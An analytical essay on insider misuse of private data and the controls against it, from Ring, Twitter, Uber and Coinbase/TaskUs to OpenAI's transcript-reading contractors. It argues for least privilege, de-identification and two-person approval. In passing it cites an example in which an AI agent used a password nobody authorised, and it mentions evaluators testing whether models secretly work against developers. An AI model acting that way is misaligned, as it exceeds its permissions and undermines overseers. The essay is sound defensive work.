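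Meta called the allegations distorted claims from a former employee it had dismissed for poor performance, according to BOOM's *Former WhatsApp Security Chief Sues Meta Over Alleged Data Access Flaw*. Meta also said the US Department of Labor had already dismissed Baig's earlier retaliation complaint, Analytics Insight reported. Baig says Meta dismissed him for raising the alarm. He says this happened less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he had gone to the US financial regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

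Baig's central claim is about what engineers could do, and it is not evidence that any of them looked up a user improperly. But if he is right about the missing audit trail, Meta would have had little way of knowing if they had.

### Which controls were missing

| Case | How it came to light | What followed | Missing or weak control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2010 | Parents and children complained | Google dismissed him | A check on why he was opening particular accounts |
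| Uber manager, 2014 | The reporter found him waiting for her | Uber disciplined him | Limiting live journey data to staff who needed it |
| Other Uber staff, to 2016 | Internal audits and, probably, colleagues' reports | Uber dismissed fewer than 10 people | Approval before a search; prompt follow-up of alerts |
| Twitter employees, 2014–15 | Intelligence agencies warned Twitter about Alzabarah | A jury convicted Abouammo; Alzabarah fled | Removing access a job did not need; reviewing the access records |
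| Ring employees, 2017–19 | Colleagues and a whistleblower reported them | Ring dismissed the 2017 offender; a court imposed new rules | Limiting access by job; monitoring who watched what |
| WhatsApp engineers (alleged risk, no known misuse) | Baig cites an internal security exercise | Baig sued; Meta denies the claims | Access limits and an audit trail, if Baig is right |

Uber's audit team is the only one in the table that caught anyone through monitoring, and the evidence that it did comes from Spangenberg. In the other cases, the company learned of the misuse from a victim, a colleague or an outside agency.

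Access records help catch misuse only if someone examines them. Twitter's were detailed enough for prosecutors to list the dates on which Abouammo had opened a given account more than four years earlier. But Twitter apparently did not question Alzabarah until the intelligence warning, by which time he had opened thousands of accounts.

The most common fault was giving people access they did not need. Alzabarah, most of Ring's staff and probably many of Uber's could open data unrelated to their work, and removing that access would have prevented much of the harm. It would do less to stop someone like Barksdale, or a safety reviewer at an AI company, whose job requires opening private material. The company also has to control which records these people open, or check afterwards which ones they opened.

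The court order that settled the Ring case required the company to adopt many of the missing controls. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring must run a privacy and security programme for 20 years. It may let people review customers' private recordings for only five reasons:

- to comply with the law or a legal demand
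- to investigate suspected or actual illegal activity
- to establish, exercise or defend its legal rights
- to prevent physical or other harm, or financial loss
- for another purpose to which the customer has expressly agreed

Reviewers must attest that they will watch a recording only for the purpose Ring has specified, and Ring must train them to do so. Ring must log each time an employee or contractor opens a recording. At least once a year, it must check that each person still needs access. Such a check might have ended Alzabarah's leftover permission at Twitter. Independent assessors must examine the programme at the start and every two years after that.

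Ring also agreed to pay $5.8 million, which the FTC set aside for customer refunds. The order required Ring to delete the recordings from before March 2018 that its staff had reviewed for research. Ring also had to delete any models or algorithms developed from those recordings, unless doing so was technically infeasible.

The order binds only Ring, but some of its terms are stricter than those AI companies set for themselves. Ring cannot have staff review private recordings to improve its products unless the customer expressly agrees, and accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement. Users of personal ChatGPT accounts, by contrast, have to opt out.

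The order is more permissive for safety work and does not require consent for investigating suspected crime or preventing harm. Similar rules would let AI companies do much of their review after a flag without consent. In those cases, customers depend on the reviewer's promise, the training and the log. The rules on human review do not require a second person to approve each viewing.

### Why the number of known cases reveals little

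The FTC alleged that Ring had "no idea" how many of its employees had misused their access, because it had no basic way to detect improper viewing before February 2019. The FTC thought it highly likely that many other incidents had gone unnoticed.

The number of cases a company finds depends on how much misuse occurs and how much of it the company catches. A company that dismisses nine people had about 18 offenders if it caught half of them, and about 450 if it caught one in fifty. Uber's "fewer than 10" is consistent with either catch rate. A company that improves its monitoring may also find more cases at first, and so look worse than one that isn't checking.

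The cases that come to light probably involve unusually careless or conspicuous people. Barksdale boasted about his access, and the Uber manager went out to meet the person he had been tracking. If an employee reads a stranger's messages once, out of curiosity, and tells nobody, the victim won't know to complain.

Companies also have little reason to publicise what they find. Google dismissed Barksdale in July 2010, and the public learned of it from Gawker that September. Uber disclosed its number of dismissals in response to an investigation by Reveal.

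The record could also overstate the risk. Ring and Uber drew regulators' attention partly because their controls were so poor, so they are a bad guide to misuse at a company with better ones. Most of the conduct also took place at least seven years ago. A handful of dismissals among thousands of people with access does not suggest that the typical employee is untrustworthy.

For the same reasons, a lack of public cases involving AI conversations would be weak evidence that reviewers behave well. Someone using a personal ChatGPT or Claude account cannot see who has opened a conversation, so a victim would usually find out only if the reader did something that revealed it. Reports can also take years to emerge. The FTC made Ring's 2017 incidents public almost six years later, and the Twitter look-ups of 2014 and 2015 became public in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022,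 so a case from its first year or two could easily still be unknown.

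## What changes when contractors do the reading?

AI companies use outside contractors to read some conversations and reasoning traces. There may be thousands of these contractors. The AI company still decides what they can open, but another firm often hires, pays and supervises them.

Barksdale and the Ring employees chose their own victims. A contractor could do the same, but outsourced workers also attract people who want to buy data in bulk. In a case made public in 2025, criminals bribed customer-service agents working for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customers' records.

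### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the replies, under the internal name Project Lily. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that the contractors may see whole conversations, some containing sensitive personal information. Their ratings help train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

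*Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes the steps a contractor follows. The contractor reads the user's prompt and writes a short summary of what the person seems to want. They then compare four replies to the prompt, mark at least three passages in each, and explain what is right or wrong with them. Overuse of emojis is a typical fault. They score each reply from 1, for unusable, to 7, for one that could hardly be better.

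Contractors do not check facts beyond obvious mistakes, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, but one contractor called it "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another.

Contractors don't need to know who wrote a prompt to do this job, and they do not see usernames. OpenAI also runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which removes personal information. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. The summary appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live.

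Suppose a summary mentions that the user teaches the cello in a small Alaskan town and is going through a divorce. Anyone from the town would know who it was, even without a name. OpenAI may have a good reason to include the summary, since ChatGPT can use its memories when it replies, and without the summary a contractor might misjudge why it wrote what it did. Even so, including it partly undoes the anonymity gained by removing the username.

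OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. Constantin reports that OpenAI also warns on its Privacy Filter page that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Short chats are therefore a particular problem. If the filter misses a name, the contractor might also copy it into a second document when summarizing the request.

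Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. The reviewers could be staff, contractors or both. According to Constantin, it does this only for users who switch a setting on, and it removes account identifiers first. On personal ChatGPT accounts, the equivalent setting is on unless the user switches it off. At either company, detaching the account from a conversation does not by itself remove names from the text.

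TechRadar's *5 things businesses and users should remember when using AI chatbots* mentions reports that contractors reviewing Meta's AI conversations also sometimes saw unredacted health information, financial records and identifying data. The article is an opinion piece by the founder of a company that sells redaction software, so it is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's admission makes the claim easy to believe.

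Someone who works with the Lily prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea a contractor might analyse their conversations. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told them, but pointed to a help page after publication. OpenAI states in its help pages that service providers may read content to improve its models, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used", though many people use ChatGPT to discuss such information.

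No Lily contractor is publicly known to have sold a conversation or threatened the person who wrote it. The contractors appear to rate whatever prompts they receive, which would make it hard to look up an ex-partner. The reporting contains little about safety review, which separate teams handle, or about raw reasoning traces. It is not known how many conversations contractors have read, or in what share of them the filter failed.

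The project produced one confirmed leak, which is how the public learned of it. 404 Media saw internal manuals, Slack messages and real users' prompts, so someone with access must have shown private text to an outsider. OpenAI says it limits access to people who need it, logs every access, trains authorised personnel in privacy and binds service providers to confidentiality, but those measures did not prevent the disclosure. The source may well have acted in users' interests, but someone with worse motives could have sold the same prompts.

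### Checking the contractors' work

A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described how contractors check one another. It draws on more internal documents and on interviews with three people working on various OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI models. Some projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, although it isn't clear how many read real conversations.

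On these projects, some contractors review other contractors' ratings. The reviewer presumably has to see the prompt to judge whether a rating is fair, so quality control means that more people read the same conversation.

The second contractor looks for AI use, among other things. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work, including translation tools and the writing assistant Grammarly. One contractor told Cox "there are tons that have been caught" breaking this rule. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

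Cox presents this mainly as a threat to the quality of the models, because training on AI-written text can make them worse. It is also a privacy risk, because a contractor who wants another chatbot to write a critique will probably paste in the user's prompt, and a company the user has never dealt with may then store it. One contractor who had lost the job over AI use told Cox that they "just needed a little boost". This person fits the description of a careless insider.

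Reviewers check contractors' work for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. These checks would do little to catch data theft, because a contractor who copied a conversation and then rated it carefully would pass. Contractors also post examples in Slack to ask colleagues whether a piece of work looks AI-written, and if an example quotes the user's prompt, everyone in the channel can see it.

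Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage, sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one. They doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That defence makes some sense when a company averages the ratings, but a safety flag may have only one reader, and if that person decides at random, they can dismiss a real threat.

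### How criminals bought Coinbase's customer records

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, had used customer-service staff from TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company, since 2017. Many worked in Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that criminals bribed support agents to share customers' records.

In Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, the company listed what the agents may have taken:

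- names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth
- the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and masked bank account numbers
- images of passports, driving licences and other identity documents
- account balances and transaction histories

The agents could not see passwords or the private keys that control a customer's cryptocurrency, so the thieves had to persuade customers to hand over the money. Callers posed as Coinbase staff and used the stolen details to sound convincing.

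An anonymous person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that this person's team bribed the agents and collected the data, then passed it to others who were good at deceiving customers. The person said the groups had agreed to split the proceeds. Two security researchers found the person credible, and a crypto investigator thought the account matched how such groups operate. If the account is true, people who bribe insiders for data don't need to know how to exploit it themselves.

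The breach affected 69,461 people, according to the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications*, which records the cause as "insider wrongdoing". Coinbase told Fortune (2025) that this was less than 1% of the customers who traded on it in a typical month. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It estimated the total cost of the breach at $180 million to $400 million.

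A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs agents in India earned between $500 and $700 a month. Lawyers suing TaskUs on behalf of Coinbase's customers allege that the conspirators received $200 for each photograph of a customer's account. At that price, three or four photographs would match a month's wages.

In *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, Weiss (2025) reports the lawyers' further claims that one employee in Indore began stealing data in September 2024, sometimes took 200 photographs in a day, and had details of more than 10,000 customers on her phone. At $200 each, 200 photographs would bring in $40,000 in a day, or roughly five to seven years' pay. That is so much that I would treat the two figures with caution, at least in combination, but a much smaller bribe would still have been tempting.

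The number of insiders who took part is still unclear. Coinbase refers to "a small number". The lawyers describe a network that included team leaders and operations managers. TaskUs calls the allegations meritless and says it found only two employees who had stolen data. It also claims that criminals targeted other outsourcing companies and Coinbase's own employees. A person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts that some of the attempts on other outsourcers succeeded.

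### Catching the agents without seeing the campaign

TaskUs caught an employee photographing her work computer with her personal phone, five former employees told Reuters (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the same report, Coinbase had known about a leak at TaskUs since January 2025. Three of the former employees said TaskUs had informed Coinbase immediately.

In a filing quoted in Security Affairs' *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*, Coinbase told the US financial regulator that its own monitoring had also caught support staff opening data "without business need" in the months before the extortion email arrived in May. The company dismissed the staff and warned customers who might be affected, but it did not conclude that the incidents belonged to a single campaign until after it received the email.

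Coinbase did better than Twitter, but dismissing the agents did not recover the data. Coinbase dates the breach to 26 December 2024, while the lawyers' account would put its start more than three months earlier. Coinbase told Maine it discovered the breach on 11 May 2025, long after it had begun to find individual offenders. Investigators at an AI company could make the same mistake if they treated each improper look-up as one person's lapse without asking whether someone was paying for several of them.

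In January 2025, TaskUs dismissed 226 people who worked on Coinbase's account in Indore. The lawyers allege that the conspiracy had spread so far that TaskUs could not identify everyone involved. If only two people stole data, as TaskUs maintains, more than 220 others lost their jobs because of them. The lawyers also allege that in February TaskUs dismissed the human resources team investigating the breach.

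Coinbase has since ended its relationship with TaskUs. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that a former customer-service agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy* reports that lawyers for the Coinbase customers also point to a 2022 lawsuit alleging that TaskUs employees stole data about customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency.

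The AI reviewer most like a Coinbase support agent is a safety investigator who can search accounts. Support agents have to open named customers' records to help them, and a criminal wants them to open those same records. A Lily contractor would be less useful to someone with a particular target, because contractors don't see usernames and probably can't choose which conversations they read. They could still sell a batch of conversations, or pick out the few whose writers had revealed who they were.

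Coinbase also made the stolen records less useful. Flagged accounts now need extra identity checks for large withdrawals, and their owners have to read warnings about scams. An AI company could similarly tell a user to change a leaked password, but it has no such remedy for a leaked conversation about an affair or an illness. It therefore has more reason to keep reviewers from learning whose conversation they are reading.

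### What workplace rules can prevent

Some outsourcing firms, including TaskUs, have supplied both customer-service staff and content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. A TaskUs white paper on security (2016) listed background checks, staff training, physical security and incident response among the company's controls. TaskUs published the paper about eight years before the Coinbase thefts, so the company had already thought about the problem.

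The table sets out what six common practices can contribute when the work is reading transcripts.

| Practice | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Background screening | Hiring someone with a false identity or a record of fraud | An honest recruit who later accepts a bribe |
| Supervised rooms without phones | Photographing the screen | Remembering a secret; a supervisor who takes part |
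| Locked-down computers | Downloading transcripts or pasting them into another chatbot | Reading or photographing what is on the screen |
| Confidentiality agreements | Casual gossip, by making the penalty clear | Someone who expects nobody to find out |
| Short contracts | Access that continues for years after the need has passed | More people passing through, each with less to lose |
| Layered subcontracting | Little, unless each firm sees only part of the data | Confusion over who is watching whom |

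A phone-free room can matter more than a better-protected computer, as the photographs in Indore show, because blocking downloads does not stop someone from photographing the screen. A photograph also leaves no copy on the company's system, so an investigator may see only that an agent opened a record, which is a routine part of the job. A long transcript would take many photographs, but the merger price or the hospital visits in the Brantwick example would fit in one.

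For people working at home, TaskUs has offered company laptops, two-factor login and a VPN, an encrypted connection to the company's network. It also uses virtual desktops, which run on a remote computer and send the worker a picture of the screen. Virtual desktops can keep customer files off the laptop, but someone else in the room could still read over the worker's shoulder.

Morgan Lewis' *Key considerations for service providers* (2026) recommends that outsourcing contracts include rules for working from home. The law firm's suggestions include requirements for network passwords and updates, and limits on who may use the worker's devices or connection, including members of the household. An office supervisor can see who is at a desk, but when staff work from home, the client depends much more on their promise to follow the rules.

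The employee at the centre of the lawsuit over the Coinbase thefts worked at a TaskUs service centre, though, so it would be wrong to blame remote work. Some of Reuters' sources had heard about the photographing from colleagues who saw it, so working near other people may have helped to expose her. If the lawyers are right about the team leaders and managers, it also made recruiting accomplices easier.

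Confidentiality agreements and short contracts affect honest workers more than thieves. The contractors who spoke to Cox about OpenAI were not permitted to talk to the press, and asked for anonymity. The fear of dismissal that stops a contractor from gossiping about a user could also stop them from reporting that the privacy filter isn't working. Short contracts can make this worse, because an employer can silence a complaint by not renewing the worker's contract.

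Subcontracting also splits the relevant information between two companies. The client holds the records of what people opened, while the supplier knows who was at work, who seemed short of money and who had recently made a new friend on the team. Neither has all of it unless they share it quickly. The dispute between Coinbase and TaskUs over who was involved suggests that a client and supplier may still disagree after an incident. OpenAI also stores some content on service providers' systems, so a customer has to trust the supplier's security as well as its staff.

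### Would stricter surveillance be enough?

Surveillance catches some people. Coinbase's monitoring found agents opening records without a business reason, and someone noticed the phone in Indore. A company that removed these checks to show trust would be making a mistake.

But both came after the agents had begun to copy data, and neither gave the agents a reason to refuse the next offer. Sergio Garcia, who founded the crypto investigations company Tracelon, told Weiss and Roberts that low pay made support agents the weakest point in the chain. That is one investigator's judgment. Many badly paid people never steal, and TaskUs's reported wages were above India's economic output per person. But the difference in pay still supports Garcia's view. A Lily contractor on more than $50 an hour earns $200 in less than four hours, while an agent in Indore needed more than a week to earn it.

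Paying contractors more would mostly raise the price of bribing them. This would help against a criminal who wants thousands of records cheaply, but much less against a government that wants information on one dissident or a rival lab that wants raw reasoning traces. The Saudi payments to Abouammo, for example, came to $300,000.

The evidence on turnover is thinner. In an undated brochure, TaskUs reported more than 200 applicants a week in Indore and more than 6,600 a week elsewhere, but those figures don't show how many people left. A supplier that hires at such a scale will probably know its recruits less well than a small team knows its members. Contractors also keep whatever they remember after they leave, and those dismissed for using AI may hold a grudge.

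Distressing work could make reviewers careless, or less willing to protect a company they resent. Google sets minimum wellbeing standards for suppliers whose moderators handle graphic, violent or sexual material, but does not present them as a defence against leaks. I know of no study showing that better support for reviewers reduces theft. The contractor who sabotaged ratings told Cox that they had felt guilty about the work, and the one who lost a job for using AI had felt "no joy" in it. Two anonymous accounts prove very little, but they show how a reviewer can stop caring without being bribed.

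Surveillance can also discourage reports from coworkers, the people a company most needs to hear from. A colleague exposed the Ring employee who watched women's recordings, and colleagues saw the photographs being taken in Indore. If 226 people may lose their jobs because someone reports one thief, a worker has a strong reason to stay silent. An AI company could reduce that fear by promising not to punish a whole team for one member's offence, and by letting contractors report problems without going through their own supervisor.

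For these reasons I don't think stricter surveillance is enough, particularly for contractors. Removing identities before anyone reads the text does more, because it helps even when a reviewer is willing to sell what they read. OpenAI could start with the memory summaries and show contractors only the details that affected the reply.

### Protecting the people who read

Reviewers can become targets. Someone who lost their account, or whose threats led to a police visit, may want to know which reviewer was responsible. A list of reviewers would also help anyone looking for someone to bribe or blackmail, so keeping it private protects users as well as staff.

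Anthropic leaves employees' names out of its Access Transparency records. This seems like the right compromise to me, as long as Anthropic keeps the names internally and can act on them. Customers usually need to know only that someone opened a transcript and why, but an investigator needs to know exactly who opened it.

Secrecy offers only limited protection because reviewers know one another. The customers' lawyers allege that the employee in Indore and an accomplice recruited other TaskUs staff, much as Abouammo put Saudi officials in touch with Alzabarah.

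## How do access limits and two-person rules work?

Access limits keep most transcripts out of a reviewer's reach, which protects those transcripts even if training and the threat of dismissal fail to stop the reviewer from taking a bribe. The limits follow the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving each person only the access that their current task needs. A *two-person rule* also requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it happens or to take part in it.

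### Building a review system

In the Brantwick example, an AI agent used a password that nobody had told it to use, and an automated system flagged the transcript. Someone at the AI company has to review the flag, but can do so without knowing the password, the takeover price or why the finance director visits a hospital. Suppose every employee can initially open everything, as at Ring in early 2017, and the company tightens access one step at a time.

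Access limits begin by tying permission to people's jobs. A contractor who rates chatbot answers can open the rating queue, an engineer who maintains the billing system can't open any transcripts, and only the team that handles unauthorised access can open Brantwick's. This *role-based* permission would have prevented most of Ring's staff from viewing footage of customers' bedrooms. It doesn't stop members of the permitted team from misusing what they see, and permissions go out of date as people change jobs. Twitter's Alzabarah may have had access to users' details only because nobody had removed an old permission.

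The nonprofit evaluator METR applies a narrow version of this rule to its own staff. METR (2026) explained in February that only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can generate or see that model's output, and that METR's software blocks everyone else from the transcripts. METR also periodically reviews permissions to catch any that its normal process for adding and removing access missed.

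Under role-based permission alone, members of the unauthorised-access team could still look up anyone they liked, so the company's next step is to remove their ability to search. The system assigns each reviewer a random case from the queue, and the reviewer can open only that transcript. This makes it very hard for a reviewer to read her ex-husband's conversations. Most people never have a conversation flagged, and if one of his were, it would have a 0.5% chance of reaching her on a team of 200. But reviewers can still misuse the transcripts they are assigned, and the Oxcombe takeover price is just as valuable to one who sees it by chance.

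Some investigators need to search because they can't trace a network of fraudulent accounts by waiting for the queue to deliver them one by one. The company could require each search to start from an open case, show the results as account numbers with a reason for each match, and require separate permission before the investigator reads any text.

With *just-in-time access*, the company grants access for one stated purpose and the system withdraws it automatically after a short time. This prevents leftover permissions like Alzabarah's and makes a stolen login less useful, because for most of the year the login gives no access to users' data. An engineer who needs the data for two hours a month would have access for 24 hours a year, a little over 1% of normal working time. A full-time reviewer needs access all day, so the time limit does little for that job unless each grant covers a single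 case and ends when the reviewer closes it. Even then, the reviewer can misuse the transcript while it is open, for example by taking a few seconds to note down a takeover price.

The company can also hide identities until someone needs them. The reviewer sees a case number instead of the account name, and software replaces "Brantwick" and "Oxcombe" with "Company A" and "Company B". A reviewer who wants to blackmail someone then can't tell whose secret it is, and one who wants to trade on the information doesn't know which shares to buy. The main weakness is text that identifies its writer without naming them, like the memory summaries that OpenAI's contractors saw.

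Sometimes the company does need the user's name, because the police have to know whom to visit. The first reviewer could judge how serious the threat is, and a separate small team could unlock the account details if it is serious enough. Most reviewers would then never learn whose conversation they had read.

Under a ban on bulk export, reviewers read one transcript at a time on a company computer that blocks downloading, printing and copying. This would prevent someone from taking thousands of conversations in an afternoon to sell, and prevent a careless researcher from exposing a dataset by losing a laptop. It would not stop someone from photographing the screen, as the TaskUs employee in Indore did. Researchers who study reasoning traces in bulk can't work one transcript at a time, but the company can run their programs where the data is stored and release only the results.

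Anthropic uses a related method to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights fill such a large file that a slow connection gives the company time to notice the theft. A speed limit protects a transcript much less, because its most valuable line may be short enough to send quickly even over a slow connection.

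At some point these rules will get in the way of an urgent case. For example, a reviewer might read at 3 a.m. about an attack planned for that morning, with nobody available to unlock the user's account details. *Emergency access*, often called break-glass access after the alarms behind glass panels, lets the reviewer unlock them alone. The system alerts other people at once, and someone else must examine the decision afterwards.

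Emergency access prevents misuse indirectly, by removing a good excuse for staff to keep broad permanent access or borrow a colleague's login. A dishonest reviewer could still invent an emergency, and checking the access the next day would be too late to protect the victim's privacy.

Hospitals have long experience with this problem, because a doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient who isn't assigned to them. Røstad and Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff used exceptions to the normal access limits so often that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Many staff gave standard or uninformative reasons, and there were too many entries to check for misuse. An AI company should expect the same unless it keeps emergency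 access rare enough to review every use.

### From missile launches to cloud computing

The best-known two-person rule protects American nuclear weapons. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at almost the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The US military also forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each of the two people present must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Other organisations that copy the rule can easily lose this second condition, and a second person who doesn't understand the work provides little check on the first.

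In June 2013, Keith Alexander, then director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. The change followed a leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists a large collection of the NSA's secret documents. Snowden had worked as a system administrator, and maintaining the systems that held secret files gave him wide access to them.

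Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had introduced two-person access to its data centres but did not consistently lock the server racks inside them. The inspector general also found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access. A two-person rule protects only the actions it covers, and too many people at the NSA could still take sensitive actions outside it.

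Google uses a version of the two-person rule that doesn't require both people to be in the same room. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues at Google, calls this multi-party authorisation. When an engineer requests a sensitive action, the software blocks it until a colleague approves. This guards against mistakes as well as malice, because the colleague may notice that the engineer has typed the wrong server name.

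Google's engineers warn that two-person approval can fail because people find it hard to refuse a request from their manager or a senior colleague. Approvers therefore need a discreet way to report requests that worry them. An attacker who took control of many identical office computers could also send a request from one and approve it from another, so the engineers suggest requiring a further approval from a separate, better-protected device for the most sensitive actions.

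With *Access Approval*, a service for business customers of Google Cloud, the second person works for the customer. When Google staff want to open the customer's data, for example to solve a support problem, the customer gets a request and can refuse it. Exceptions include legal demands and some service outages. The main advantage is that a corrupt Google employee can't recruit a colleague as the approver, and the approver has a strong reason to protect the data. However, the customer may know little about the technical problem and will probably approve most requests that sound plausible.

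This arrangement suits support work much better than safety review. An AI company that suspects a customer of planning an attack cannot reasonably ask that customer for permission to read the evidence.

### Does anyone need approval to read a transcript?

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to model weights, a control it announced in the same 2025 document as the speed limit. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google consumer policies described earlier commits the company to a similar rule for transcripts, though the companies may have such rules internally.

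Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and may review conversations for abuse. It has stated in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* that reviewers can open prompts and replies only after its monitoring system flags them. Reviewers retrieve each item by its request number, work on specially secured computers and need just-in-time approval from a team manager.

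Microsoft's arrangement combines several of the steps above with approval from a second person, a manager. It does not specify whether the manager approves each transcript or a longer period of work. The manager is on the reviewer's team, so the two may share loyalties and pressure to clear the queue.

Requiring a second person's approval makes more sense for copying a model's weights than for opening every transcript. Few people need to copy weights, so approvers can consider each request carefully. Safety staff open transcripts all day, so their approvers would soon be approving requests without checking them, and the extra staff would cost money. For transcripts, a company could require a second approval only for unusual and dangerous steps, such as searching for a named person, revealing a user's identity or exporting a set of raw reasoning traces.

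Dismissing a serious flag should probably be on that list too. Access limits don't stop a reviewer from closing a case because the offender is a friend. A second reviewer who judged the case without seeing the first decision might catch this.

### How much does a second person help?

Suppose that a share *p* of the staff is corrupt, and that a corrupt employee asks to open something they should not. The system picks a colleague at random to approve the request. A corrupt approver always agrees, while an honest one refuses most bad requests but waves through a share *r* of them. The chance that a randomly chosen requester is corrupt and gets approval is:

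*p* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

The first *p* is the chance that the requester is corrupt. The bracket is the chance that the request is approved, either because the approver is also corrupt or because an honest approver lets it through.

If 1% of staff are corrupt, the results are as follows.

| Approver | Chance that a random requester is corrupt and gets access |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Honest approvers refuse every bad request (*r* = 0) | 0.01% |
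| Honest approvers miss one in ten (*r* = 10%) | 0.11% |
| Honest approvers miss half (*r* = 50%) | About 0.5% |

An attentive approver reduces the chance of improper access a hundredfold, while an inattentive one only halves it. Corrupt approvers are too rare to affect this calculation much, so the result depends almost entirely on how carefully honest approvers read the request.

The table covers a single attempt. If honest approvers miss one bad request in ten, a corrupt employee has about an 11% chance of success each time. If refusals have no consequences, the employee can keep trying and has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A refused request should therefore go to someone who will ask why the employee made it.

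The formula also assumes that a corrupt requester is no more likely than anyone else to get a corrupt approver. But corruption spreads between people who know one another, and the alleged conspirators at TaskUs included team leaders and operations managers, whom many companies would choose as approvers.

Collusion can be added by replacing the second *p* with *c*, the chance that the approver is corrupt when the requester is:

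*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*)

With *p* at 1% and *c* at 50%, the chance of improper access is 0.5%, even if honest approvers never miss a bad request. That is 50 times the figure under independence. If the requester can always choose a willing accomplice, *c* is 100% and the approver gives no protection. A company can reduce *c* by having the system choose an approver from another team without telling the requester who it is.

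Deception can also undermine the independence of the two people, even when neither is corrupt. A forged message from the legal department may fool both the requester and the approver. The approver would need to check the request with the legal department directly, using contact details that did not come from the message.

A second approval also can't prevent a leak when the request is proper. The reviewer assigned to the Brantwick case has a good reason to open it, and an honest approver should agree. The reviewer could then sell the merger plan even though the two-person rule worked as designed. Hiding the company's name would protect Brantwick better than a second approval.

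The formula leaves out deterrence, which counts in the rule's favour. Some people who would look up an ex-partner in private won't do it if they have to give a colleague a reason first. There are no public figures for how many people the rule deters, or for *p* and *r* at any AI company.

### Do second checks work in practice?

Some of the best evidence on two-person rules comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara's 2012 review, *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found too little good evidence to say whether the practice reduced errors. One randomised trial did find that it reduced errors, from about three to about two in every 1,000 doses.

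Eight years later, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues similarly found insufficient evidence that two checkers led to fewer errors or less harm than one (*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, 2020).

A study at an Australian children's hospital offers a possible explanation. Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports that the second nurse almost never checked independently. Usually the first nurse told the second what to expect, or they did the check together. Double checks required by hospital rules made no detectable difference to errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check, perhaps because they had a reason to be worried and paid attention.

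The same thing could easily happen with transcripts. An approver who first reads "suspected fraud, urgent" has seen the requester's conclusion before judging the request. It would be better to show the approver the flag and the requested action, ask whether the flag justifies the action, and then show the requester's explanation.

These studies concern honest mistakes, where the nurse checking the dose and the colleague giving it both want it to be right. A corrupt reviewer will try to make a bad request look ordinary. As a rough guide, in the trial that found a benefit, the second check left about 70% of the errors in place. If approvers missed the same share of bad requests, *r* would be about 70% and the chance in the table about 0.7%, not much better than having no approver.

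An AI company could estimate *r* directly by putting invented bad requests into the approval queue, such as a search for a named person with no open case, and counting how many its staff approve. This would not expose anyone's conversation. Approvers who know that some requests are tests might also read the real ones more carefully.

### Letting outside evaluators in

Outside evaluators are hard to fit into a system of least privilege because their job is to find what the company has missed. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such evaluators should have access equivalent to an employee's. It argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development.

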